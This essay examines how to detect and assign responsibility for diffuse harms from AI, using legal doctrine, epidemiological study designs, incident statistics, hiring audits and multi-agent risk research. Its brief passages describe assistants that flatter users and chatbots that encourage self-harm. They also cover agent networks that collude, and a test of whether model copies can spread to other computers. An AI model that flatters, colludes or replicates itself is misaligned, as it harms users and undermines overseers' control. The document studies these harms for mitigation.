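Another doctrine helps people who know what injured them but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California heard a case about DES, a drug doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer or other abnormalities years later. Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took. About 200 companies had sold DES, and they had used the same formula.

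The court allowed her to sue a group of companies that together had a substantial share of the market. A company could avoid liability by proving that it had not made her mother's pills. Otherwise it would owe a share of the damages equal to its share of the market. In any one case, this makes companies pay for pills they didn't sell, but over many cases each company pays for roughly the harm its own pills caused. A company with 60 percent of the market pays 60 percent of the losses of 1,000 daughters, which is about the same as paying all the losses of the 600 whose mothers took its pills.

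The cancer most closely linked to DES is very rare in young women whose mothers did not take the drug, so DES was the likely cause and only the maker was in doubt. By contrast, a lonely chatbot user generally knows which company's product they used, and has an account to prove it. Dividing liability by market share doesn't help them because what they can't show is that the product made them lonely.

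The doctrine would fit better where AI output doesn't identify the model that produced it. Suppose several companies' models produce the same false medical advice, and a patient reads it on a website that doesn't name the model it used. The patient may be able to prove that the advice caused an injury but not know which company to sue.

Even then, the models would have to be about equally dangerous. American courts have mostly refused to extend *Sindell* to products that vary in risk, such as asbestos, and AI models also vary a good deal in how dangerous they are. A court could adjust each company's share for how often its model gives the false advice, which a per-model evaluation could measure.

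Someone who can prove neither that AI caused their loss nor which company's AI was involved would need damages scaled to the probability of causation and then divided by market share. Suppose the loss is $10,000, the probability that AI caused it is 21 percent, and three companies have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the market. The damages would be $2,100, of which the companies would owe $1,260, $630 and $210. *Sindell* covers only the division between companies, so a court would have to go well beyond it to award the $2,100.

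### One company, several companies or everyone

If one company's model harms many people slightly, the company is responsible, and the difficulty is proving the harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, discusses the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, which caused deaths and illnesses but also harmed many people in slight, allegedly imperceptible ways. Those slight effects may be hard to prove in any one person, but each disaster came from a single plant with known operators. The company in the earlier example that tunes its assistant to flatter people is likewise a single, known source of harm. A regulator could order it to stop without identifying any victims, much as governments limit exhaust fumes without finding out whose lungs they damaged.

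If several companies' models share a flaw, how responsibility is divided depends on how the harm comes about. Three patterns are possible.

When every employer rejects an applicant, any one of them could have prevented that total exclusion by accepting the applicant. Each employer therefore made a difference, and none can say that the exclusion would have happened anyway.

The effects of political bias may simply add up. If three companies' assistants each shift their own users' opinions, each company is responsible for the part of the harm it would prevent by removing its own assistant's bias.

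The defence that no single contribution made the difference is most tempting when any one company's model would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose a person hears the same false claim from three assistants and would have believed it after hearing it from one. If only one company had corrected its model, the person would still have believed the claim. Parfit discusses two men who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot would have killed. Neither man can excuse himself by pointing to the other. On Thompson's adjusted test, each company's model counts as a cause.

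Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The hiring case looks like fragmented responsibility, not a void, even if no employer is to blame for an applicant being rejected everywhere. Each employer is responsible for its own rejection, and a supplier that sold them all the same flawed component is responsible for the fact that the rejections coincide.

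The defence is strongest when the harm comes from everyone using AI reasonably. A programmer who asks an AI system about a bug, and so never posts the solution on a public forum, has done nothing wrong by ordinary standards. The choice might still be wrong under Kagan's test if the total loss of public knowledge exceeded the total benefit to programmers. But nobody knows whether it does, and it would be unreasonable to expect a programmer to work it out before fixing a bug.

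Blaming programmers as a group does not help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains that collective responsibility associates both causing harm and deserving blame with groups rather than individuals. But people who use the same software have no way to decide anything together, so as a group they could not have chosen differently.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people can share responsibility for an injustice without being to blame for it. Her main example is a working-class single mother in an American city who is at risk of homelessness. Landlords, employers, planners and other tenants may all have followed accepted rules, yet together they have left her with nowhere affordable to live. Young called this structural injustice. She argued that everyone who takes part in such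 a process shares a forward-looking responsibility to work with others to change it. How much a person should do depends partly on their power to influence the process and how much they benefit from it.

Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that people who keep failing to meet a forward-looking duty must at some point be to blame for it. Kahn allows that we can hold people responsible for a bad outcome if they neglected duties that would have prevented it. So a harm may be no one's fault when it first appears, but later become the fault of people who knew about it and had the power to act but did nothing.

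### When a few companies serve most users

The number of contributors to a harm depends on what one counts. If a billion people use assistants from three companies, each user has a negligible share of any harm, but only three organisations decide how the assistants behave. A diffuse harm that depends on those decisions has very few contributors, and each of them makes a large difference. Someone is then usually responsible, even if no reply is faulty and no user could prove a case.

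Companies can answer that competition leaves them little choice. Suppose a company with 60 percent of users makes its assistant less flattering, and half of those users leave for rivals that flatter as much as it used to. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, it falls by 30 percent instead of 60, which is still a great deal for one decision to prevent. If nearly all the users left, the company could prevent very little alone, and the case for a rule that binds every company would be stronger. Thompson's reply to "someone else would have" still applies to any company that keeps flattering people.

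Concentration among developers does less to settle who is responsible when the harm comes from an assistant's usefulness. An assistant that answers programming questions well may draw people away from a public forum however carefully its developer designs it, and worse answers would hurt the people who need them. The developers are not at fault in the way that a company profiting from flattery is. On Young's view, they would still have more responsibility than users for finding a remedy, because they have more power and gain more from the arrangement.

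A developer also loses control of a model when it publishes the model for anyone to download. Thousands of businesses may then modify it and build it into their products. The developer can correct the next version but can't recall the copies. It remains responsible for the flaws it introduced, while those who adapt the model become responsible for their changes and how they use it. A shared flaw is easier to trace to its origin when fewer companies supply these models.

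A company may also have caused a harm without being to blame for it. By Thompson's standard, it is culpable only if it knew about the harm or was negligent in not knowing. Slight effects are hard to detect, so a company can plausibly claim ignorance, and it can do so for longer if it never studies its users. This excuse becomes weaker as the number of users grows, because a large company can run the trials needed to detect such effects.

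## Treating AI use as an exposure in a population

Parikh and colleagues would study AI use as epidemiologists study air pollution. Their unit of analysis is a whole population whose members have different amounts and kinds of contact with AI, and they want to find out how that contact changes people's health. The population includes people who are affected by an AI product but never use it, whom a company would miss even if it ran large trials on its own users.

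### Personal and ambient exposure

Pollution researchers distinguish ambient exposure, the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air, from personal exposure, the amount one person takes in. Two people in the same city can have different personal exposure if one works indoors and the other beside a main road.

Parikh and colleagues define personal exposure to AI as choosing to use it, for instance by asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure comes from algorithms that shape people's surroundings whether or not they choose to use AI. For example, a man who has never opened a chatbot may wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked his case as less urgent. Researchers therefore can't assume that people who don't use AI are unexposed.

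The two kinds of exposure need different remedies. People can reduce their personal exposure by changing their habits, but the man in the emergency department can't change how the hospital ranks patients. Unlike smoke, ambient AI exposure isn't tied to a place. One model update can alter the exposure of millions of people in many countries at once, so it may be hard to find an unaffected region for comparison.

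The categories overlap, because someone who chooses to read health advice in a feed arranged by an algorithm has both kinds of exposure. The comparison with pollution can also mislead. Parikh and colleagues stress that AI may improve health as well as harm it, and that moderate use might help people whom heavy use would hurt.

They divide exposure into five features of a person's own use and three of the institutions around them. The questions here apply these features to a 15-year-old girl.

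| Feature | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Access | Does she have her own phone and a reliable connection? |
| Tools | Does she use a general assistant, a companion app or both? |
| Intensity | How often does she use them, for how long, and is this rising? |
| Purpose | Does she want help with homework, health advice or company? |
| Dependency | How much does she rely on them? |
| Regulation | What does the law in her country require of the company? |
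| Platform governance | How long does the company keep her chats, and what safety filters does it use? |
| Model properties | What data did the developer train the model on, and how often does it update the model? |

A yes-or-no question about AI use would hide most of the differences in how people use it. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 57 percent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But 73 percent of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Better-educated people also tend to be healthier, so a simple comparison might find AI users in better health even if AI had no effect on their health.

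### A year-long study of chatbots and depression

Parikh and colleagues compare existing experiments on AI to studying diet by giving people one meal in a laboratory. These experiments can reveal a mechanism, such as a biased writing assistant changing its user's opinion, but they can't measure the effects of sustained use. Companies have also often replaced the model by the time the results appear. The criticism applies less to the trials described earlier that followed people for several weeks, though a month is still short for an illness that may take a year to develop.

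Their alternative is a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. They propose it as an illustration and have not run it. Researchers would:

1. Recruit people aged 13 to 17 who have never had a diagnosis of depression.
2. Track their chatbot use for 12 months, using questionnaires and phone software that records app use.
3. Count those who become depressed, meaning that they score at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a questionnaire for adolescents, or receive a clinical diagnosis.
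4. Adjust for other differences between heavier and lighter users, including earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

Adjusting for mood is difficult because mood and chatbot use can affect each other. If a girl's low mood in March led her to use a chatbot more in April, researchers need to adjust for that mood. But if her chatbot use in February contributed to the low mood, an ordinary adjustment would remove part of the harm they want to measure.

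Parikh and colleagues recommend statistical methods designed for exposures that change over time. One such method gives more weight to people whose use was unusual given their history, such as girls who felt low but did not turn to a chatbot. In the weighted data, earlier mood no longer predicts use. The method adjusts only for causes that the researchers have measured. They would also have to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of whatever the girls gave up to make time for it.

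The study would have to be large. If 10 percent of adolescents would become depressed within a year without chatbots and 11 percent with them, even a randomised trial would need about 14,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Companies have records of far more people than that, but their logs contain only users. Parikh and colleagues liken this to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, but there is no comparable estimate for non-users. People who stop using a product also disappear from its logs, including any who stopped because it harmed them.

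Logs are still useful for comparing two versions of a product if the company randomly assigns users to each version. To estimate the effect of using the product at all, researchers need surveys or health records that include non-users. When Parikh and colleagues wrote, no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes.

### Interference and changing versions

Including non-users solves only part of the problem, because standard methods for estimating causal effects rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption. This assumption requires that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, and that everyone treated gets the same version of the treatment.

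Interference violates the first requirement. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes infectious disease as the classic case and also gives a social example, in which a pledge of sexual abstinence may work less well once many people have taken it. One person's use of AI can change what an algorithm shows to friends, or make that person less available to them.

AI use also violates the requirement that a treatment have a single version. An assistant adapts to its user, so two people who both "use a chatbot daily" may receive very different treatments. The version can also depend on how and when someone uses the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found that the same OpenAI model behaved very differently in the chat product and through the API, which programmers use to access it. Results through the API also changed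 dramatically between mid-August and early October. A researcher who tests a model through the API may therefore not be studying what the public uses.

Companies don't always announce such changes. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score 55 government policies twice a day for 30 days. Three changes to the services shifted the scores but left little or no trace in the interface. On six days, for instance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its scores changed on exactly those days. The judgments were stable overall, so the changes may have mattered little to users. But someone comparing users before and after an announced update might unknowingly include the effects of several unannounced ones.

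### How a trial can miss a harm to everyone

Suppose the pupils at a school belong to study groups of ten, and a group meets only if at least seven members come. The pupils' average loneliness score is 50. Researchers randomly choose five pupils in each group and give them a chatbot that helps with homework. Those five stop coming, so the groups stop meeting, and every pupil's loneliness score rises by three points.

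At the end of term, pupils who use the chatbot and pupils who don't both average 53, so the researchers conclude that the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. They would have found the harm if they had compared the school with a similar one that had no chatbot, where the average was still 50.

The result can be even more misleading if the chatbot also reduces loneliness. Suppose it makes each user one point less lonely than they would otherwise be.

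| | Users | Non-users in the same school | School without the chatbot | Apparent effect within the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives no comfort | 53 | 53 | 50 | None |
| Chatbot gives some comfort | 52 | 53 | 50 | One point less lonely |

In the second row, the trial finds a benefit even though every pupil is lonelier than before.

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with this problem. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, describes three effects that require a comparison between a population with a vaccination programme and one without. In the case of the comforting chatbot they are:

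- The indirect effect compares non-users with pupils at the other school: 53 − 50 = 3 points.
- The total effect compares users with pupils at the other school: 52 − 50 = 2 points.
- The overall effect compares the averages of the two schools: 52.5 − 50 = 2.5 points.

A trial within one school can't estimate any of these. Halloran adds that researchers need several populations, because two may differ for unrelated reasons.

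Interference can also hide a benefit. In *Worms*, Miguel and Kremer (2004) evaluated a programme that gave deworming drugs to Kenyan schoolchildren. Treated children are less likely to infect their classmates. A trial that randomised individual children would miss the benefit to untreated classmates, and would underestimate the benefit to treated children by comparing them with classmates whose health had also improved. The programme instead introduced treatment to whole schools in random order.

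Most of the chatbot trials described earlier recruited strangers online, who were unlikely to belong to the same study group, so their control groups were probably not affected in this way. But those trials measured the effect of one person changing their AI use while the people around them carried on as before. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide for people who run field experiments, a trial that ignores how people affect one another could greatly over- or underestimate the effect of giving everyone the programme.

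### Randomising whole schools or towns

One remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign whole groups to a treatment. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes doing this with classrooms or schools, giving some of them learning software with AI and others the same lessons without it. This is meant to stop pupils sharing AI help with the control group. Assigning whole schools would do this better than assigning classrooms, because pupils from different classes can meet at lunch.

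A larger trial in Bradford, England, uses this design to study social media. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), describes a plan to randomise 30 to 36 year groups from 10 to 12 schools, with about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. Half the year groups will have an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it at night. The others will have the same app without limits. Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children's mental health* explains that pupils in the same year group get the same version of the app so that the trial can capture effects among friends. The main outcome is anxiety after six weeks, and the researchers hope to finish their analysis by mid-summer 2027, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

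The design assumes that year groups don't much affect each other. But each school will contain both kinds of year group, so contact between siblings and friends in different years could reduce the difference between the two kinds.

Cluster trials also need more people. Pupils in the same year group share teachers and friends, which tends to make their scores similar, so each additional pupil provides less new information. If each cluster has *m* people and the correlation between two people's scores in the same cluster is *ρ*, the required sample grows by a factor of

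*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

With 140 pupils per year group and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 3.8. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would then take about 5,900 pupils in each half of the trial, instead of 1,570. Randomising towns would capture more of the interference, but researchers would need many towns. With only two, they could not distinguish the effect of AI from that of a factory closure in one of them, however many people lived there.

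### Rollouts, bans and launch dates

When a technology reaches different places at different times, researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't yet. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread college by college until September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 American colleges with repeated surveys of students.

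Braghieri and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a measure of poor mental health rises by 0.12 standard deviations at colleges that have just gained Facebook, and by 0.035 over the same period at colleges without it. Subtracting gives an effect of 0.085. They estimated an effect of this size, which they equate to a rise of two percentage points in depression from a starting level of 25 percent. The estimate covers everyone at a college, so it can include harm to students who never joined Facebook.

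The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at both sets of colleges. This needed checking because more selective colleges generally got Facebook earlier. Braghieri and colleagues allowed for steady trends that differed between colleges, and compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time.

ChatGPT became available in much of the world at once, so its release provides few comparisons of this kind. Schools could create them by introducing AI in stages. The plan for AI learning software includes a staged rollout as a fallback, in which every school eventually gets the software. If researchers randomise the order, they don't have to assume that early and late schools would otherwise have followed the same trend. They still have to separate the software's effect from other changes during the year, and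 they lose the comparison group once the last school joins.

A ban can allow a comparison by removing the exposure from one population. Italy's government banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked access there. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed only in Italy and that developers there didn't get round the block. The ban lasted only about a month, which is too short to study harms that develop slowly.

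When almost everyone has access to AI, researchers can sometimes compare tasks instead of people. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares mathematics word problems, which students could easily give to a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder for AI. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's launch, the time spent on college-level word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. The comparison assumes that AI had little effect on students' work on graph problems, which becomes less plausible as models get better at reading graphs.

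A launch date alone is weak evidence, as Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) show in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask practical questions with 90 hobby communities. After ChatGPT's launch, posts in the question communities rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the results ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

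Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found apparent effects as large as the falls of 8 to 25 percent that other researchers had reported after the launch. ChatGPT seemed to reduce posts in communities for casual curiosity by 18 percent, but these communities had already been shrinking at about that rate.

This is a reason to be more cautious about the evidence that AI drew people away from Stack Overflow, though Ibrahim and Zaki studied Reddit and the two sites may differ. Their comparison depends on AI having had much less effect on hobby communities. If people also began asking ChatGPT about their hobbies, the comparison could miss a decline in both groups.

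Researchers can also study the dates when a model is updated. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 42,000 posts and comments from a forum for people with AI partners. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, replaced GPT-4o, which many forum members preferred. The forum's tone had been growing slightly more positive, but after the release it began growing more negative.

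There was no comparison group of similar people who kept the old model, so other events could explain some of the change. Complaints about the update would also make the forum more negative without showing how people were doing in other respects. Users of a rival product might serve as a comparison, but Lee and colleagues found that some people moved their AI partners to other companies' products after the update, which would mix the two groups.

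It may be unclear which date to use as the start of exposure. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses the date when the platform began testing its AI writing tool on some users, about six months before the full launch. The researchers did not know how the tool or access to it had changed during those months.

### The ecological fallacy and its converse

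Results for whole communities are easy to misread as results for individuals. In the example of the comforting chatbot, pupils at the school with the chatbot average 52.5 for loneliness, against 50 at the other school, but the pupils who use the chatbot are one point less lonely than their classmates. Someone who saw only the school averages might conclude that the users are lonelier. This error is called the ecological fallacy.

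The same mistake can happen without any interference. Suppose a town has many lonely retired people and many teenagers who use chatbots, while another town has few of either. A comparison of the towns would link chatbots with loneliness even if none of the lonely people used one.

The converse error, sometimes called the atomistic fallacy, is to draw conclusions about a group from differences between individuals. Someone who saw only that users scored 52 and non-users 53 might recommend giving every pupil the chatbot. That would leave the whole school at 52, two points lonelier than at the start. The school may be right to keep the chatbot out even though a pupil may be right to use it once her study group has stopped meeting.

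The Facebook estimate of 0.085 is the average effect of the site's arrival on students at a college. The effect of joining on any one student could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction. Judging a model's effect on all its users from its individual replies is a version of the converse fallacy.

### What incident counts leave out

Trials and rollouts can estimate what AI causes, but regulators also want to know whether a known harm is becoming more common. The easiest evidence to find is the number of incidents in public databases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that such counts combine at least three quantities:

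*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share recorded*

Suppose the number of incidents recorded in databases rises from 100 to 300. Harm per use has tripled if use and the share of incidents recorded haven't changed, but it has fallen by more than 60 percent if use has grown fourfold and the databases now record twice the share of incidents.

News-based databases also favour some harms over others. A case enters a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises AI's role, keeps a record and reports it, and the database's maintainers then find the report and judge it relevant. If half the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, fewer than 2 percent would reach the database.

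A shocking chatbot reply to an English speaker has a good chance of being reported, especially if it spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The harm may be real, but no one person has the means to pursue it and no journalist reports it. A low count of slow or diffuse harms is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

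Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precisely worded question in a format they call SORT. Their main case study is about chatbots and self-harm:

- **Subject:** conversations between people in the United States and conversational AI systems.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the system encourages these or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** one calendar year.

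They then estimate exposure and harm in two periods and sort the result into one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

A question is labeled "unclassifiable" when the evidence is too weak to determine a direction. The labels describe direction, not size, so total harm can grow even when a trajectory is labeled "mitigating".

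### The self-harm case study

The databases were a poor guide to the trend. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harms they described rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two broad reports, one of them about OpenAI's own figures on suicidal users. The OECD's database had 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but removing duplicates and general reports left one distinct case in 2024 and three in 2025.

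Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimates from other data, combining ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services and the proportion of its users in the United States. They then applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure to users of all the main chatbots, which gave estimates of about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate harm, they multiplied each month's conversations by the proportion of bad replies, which they put at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Although total harm rose by two-thirds, they classified the trajectory as mitigating because harm per exposure fell from 60 to 33 percent.

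The classification is far from certain. The team assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent. Harm per exposure fell in roughly 82 percent of the simulated cases, but the weight for "mitigating" is lower than that because the method shifts weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction is in doubt.

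The simulation also doesn't capture a problem with the proportions of bad replies. They come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, and the team applied them to other companies' chatbots too. Because the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by these proportions, the fall in harm per exposure mostly reflects OpenAI's test results. This rate is more sensitive to errors in the proportions than to errors in the number of users, which would largely cancel out.

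The method works better when there are good sources for both the number of incidents and the amount of use. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles, and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated miles rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and the "mitigating" category received a weight of 91 percent. The team could not classify trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, or deepfake investment scams.

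Even the self-harm study counts bad replies that a reader could recognise, not injuries or gradual changes in users. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and company data for harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report.

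## Which unit fits which harm, and what developers could do with the results

A regulator who learns that a harm is becoming more common still has to find out what causes it and who could stop it. The cause may be one product, how employers use it, or the fact that they all use the same one. Researchers need a different comparison to detect each cause.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI governance usually starts from the model and asks what harm it might do. It recommends starting from the harm, mapping the people, organisations and technology that contribute to it, and only then deciding where to intervene. One of its examples is the recovery from Hurricane Katrina, which focused on the broken levee and led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly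 1,400 deaths.

The table compares six units of analysis in this way.

| Unit | Harm it can detect | Comparison needed | Who holds the data | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | A plainly bad reply or decision | The output against a rule or a correct answer | The developer, or anyone who can query the model | The developer |
| One user over time | Dependence, withdrawal, lost skills | Similar people given another version, or no AI | The developer has the chats, but only the user knows the rest | The developer and the user |
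| All models serving one need | People whom every system fails | Joint failures against the rate expected by chance | Usually no single company | Developers, buyers and suppliers of shared parts |
| Exposed population | Small average shifts, effects on non-users | Populations with more and less exposure | Survey and health agencies, with usage data from developers | Regulators and developers |
| Institution or sector | Weak oversight, loss of expertise | Similar institutions with and without AI | Employers, hospitals, schools | The institution and its regulator |
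| Network of AI agents | Errors or collusion that arise between agents | The network against the same agents working alone | Whoever runs the network, often several companies | Network operators and developers |

As with car exhaust, the unit that detects a harm need not be the one where somebody fixes it.

### Networks of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or running software. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* is about agents whose outputs become one another's inputs. It defines an emergent systemic risk as a property of the group that arises from how the agents interact, makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable, and cannot be detected by testing single models.

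Suppose a shop uses three agents to handle refunds. The first summarises a customer's case and shortens "may have returned the item late" to "returned the item late". The second refuses the refund because the shop's rules exclude late returns. The third checks the refusal against the summary and approves it. A tester who examined each agent separately would find that the second and third had applied the rules correctly, and might consider the first agent's summary a harmless paraphrase.

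The paper proposes several measures for such networks, including "contagion velocity", the time an error takes to reach half the agents, and "misalignment diffusion", the proportion of agents that adopt a risky behaviour. A tester could plant an error in one agent and compare how fast it spreads when all agents can message each other and when each can message only a few. Dense connections spread corrections quickly as well as errors, so neither arrangement is always safer. The paper is conceptual and leaves the experiments to later work.

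Other researchers have begun experimenting on groups of agents. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) reports 33,924 games played by seven populations of AI models under five rules. The safest rule for one population could be the least safe for another, although one rule did badly with all seven by the study's reference standard. A company that finds a safe rule for its agents may therefore have to repeat the test whenever it replaces the models.

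The number of agents tested can also matter. Suppose a laboratory tests whether copies of a model can spread to other computers, and finds that small groups die out. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which agents become more capable by collaborating, so a larger group of the same agents could grow where a smaller one shrank. In one illustration, agents in a small group have only half the capability they need to multiply, but agents in a larger group have enough. The more capable each agent is, the smaller the group needs to be. Nobody has observed such growth, but the possibility is a reason to test more than one group size.

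### One hiring system at every level

In hiring, for example, the choice of unit of analysis can change an auditor's conclusion. The screening company pymetrics scored each application from 0 to 1 based on how the applicant played online games, and recommended those that scored above 0.5.

Suppose an applicant scores 0.48. An auditor who looks only at this output can check that the company recorded her games correctly and ran the right model. The auditor can't tell whether the model treats applicants of different races differently, or whether other employers have rejected her too.

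Adding up the outputs of a company's models allows a test for racial disparity. American regulators divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 may prompt an investigation. Across all of pymetrics' positions, the company's models recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold.

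When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions fell short for Black applicants. Nearly 31 percent of the Black applicants had applied to at least one of these positions. The combined results had hidden these disparities, just as equal overall rates could hide that a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. A wider unit can therefore hide a harm that a narrower one reveals. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position, which may conflict with New York City's guidance on pooling data from several employers.

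Even if a position passes this test, some of the applicants rejected for it may also be rejected for every other position. To find these people, researchers had to follow the same applicants across employers, and they found that some were rejected everywhere they applied. No single employer could have seen this in its own records, but the vendor could, and it gave the researchers access under an agreement that prevented it from editing or vetoing their work. If the employers had used different vendors, nobody would have had all the records.

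Such a table can also help researchers judge proposed remedies. Hedden and Raghavan discuss an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than merely shift it to other people. Researchers could test whether an alternative reduces exclusion by running the same applicants through both arrangements and counting those whom every employer rejects.

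Following applicants over time would show how rejection affects them. Repeated rejection may discourage people from looking for work, but pymetrics' records don't include what applicants did elsewhere. Researchers could survey people who scored just below and just above 0.5, who should be much alike, and compare how long each group kept applying.

A study of one employer as an institution would examine how its staff use the recommendations. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read. The vendor trained each model on the games of at least 50 current employees in the role. If an employer later retrained its model on people the first model had helped to select, its criteria for a good worker could narrow. Comparing the model's scores with job performance would help detect this, but the employer would also need to hire some people the model had rejected.

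People who never apply through a screening algorithm are still exposed to its effects if they compete for the same jobs. Comparing towns where employers adopted screening at different times could show whether it keeps people unemployed for longer or only changes who gets the jobs. The comparison would not identify which vendor's model was responsible.

Hiring could also become a network of agents if applicants' assistants write to employers' screening systems. Each assistant might learn which wording passes screening and copy it, until the applications are too similar to help employers choose between applicants. Testing one assistant's letters would not detect this hypothetical harm.

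### Long-term wellbeing as a training signal

A finding about thousands of people can improve a model only if a developer can turn it into something to train on. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the developer trains the model to produce more like the ones they prefer.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that this rewards what people like in the moment and largely ignores later consequences. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the specialists more productive at first, but their expertise gradually declined. If the specialists had rated each answer when they received it, their ratings would probably have reflected the gain but not the decline. The team, most of whom work at Google, advocate "long-horizon alignment", which would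 take account of how people fare over months and years.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes the case for also collecting people's judgments later, when they can see how the advice turned out. Someone who liked a chatbot's encouragement to leave a job may think differently after three months without one. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes converting measures such as loss of skill into rewards or limits during training. In its simplest form, the reward for a reply could be

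*reward = immediate rating − w × predicted long-term harm*

where *w* is the weight given to the future. Suppose people rate a flattering reply 8 and a candid one 7, and earlier studies predict long-term harms of 3 and 1. With a weight of 0.25, the flattering reply wins by 7.25 to 6.75. With a weight of 1, the candid reply wins by 6 to 5.

The prediction is the hard part because long studies are slow and follow relatively few people, whose lives also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A trial that randomly assigns people to two versions of a model can show which version is worse for them, but not which of several hundred replies caused the harm. The developer would have to identify a behaviour that differs between the versions, such as flattery, and test whether changing it alone improves the outcome.

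Denton and colleagues describe how social media platforms moved their recommendation systems from maximising clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but usually measured that value by whether people kept using the product. A person who can't stop scrolling counts as a success by that measure. AI developers could repeat the mistake, especially since, as *Position* (2026) points out, usage-based pricing and retention goals already favour replies that keep people talking.

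Choosing *w* is also a moral decision. A student may want a finished essay today even if writing it herself would teach her more, and a company that overrides her choice is being paternalistic. Denton and colleagues say developers should state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. They don't offer a way to settle these questions, and long-horizon alignment remains a proposal.

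### Joint failures as a design target

Measures of joint failure are more developed, because researchers have already used them on commercial systems and language models. A developer could run the same test cases on its own model and on rivals' public models, then mark the cases that all of them fail.

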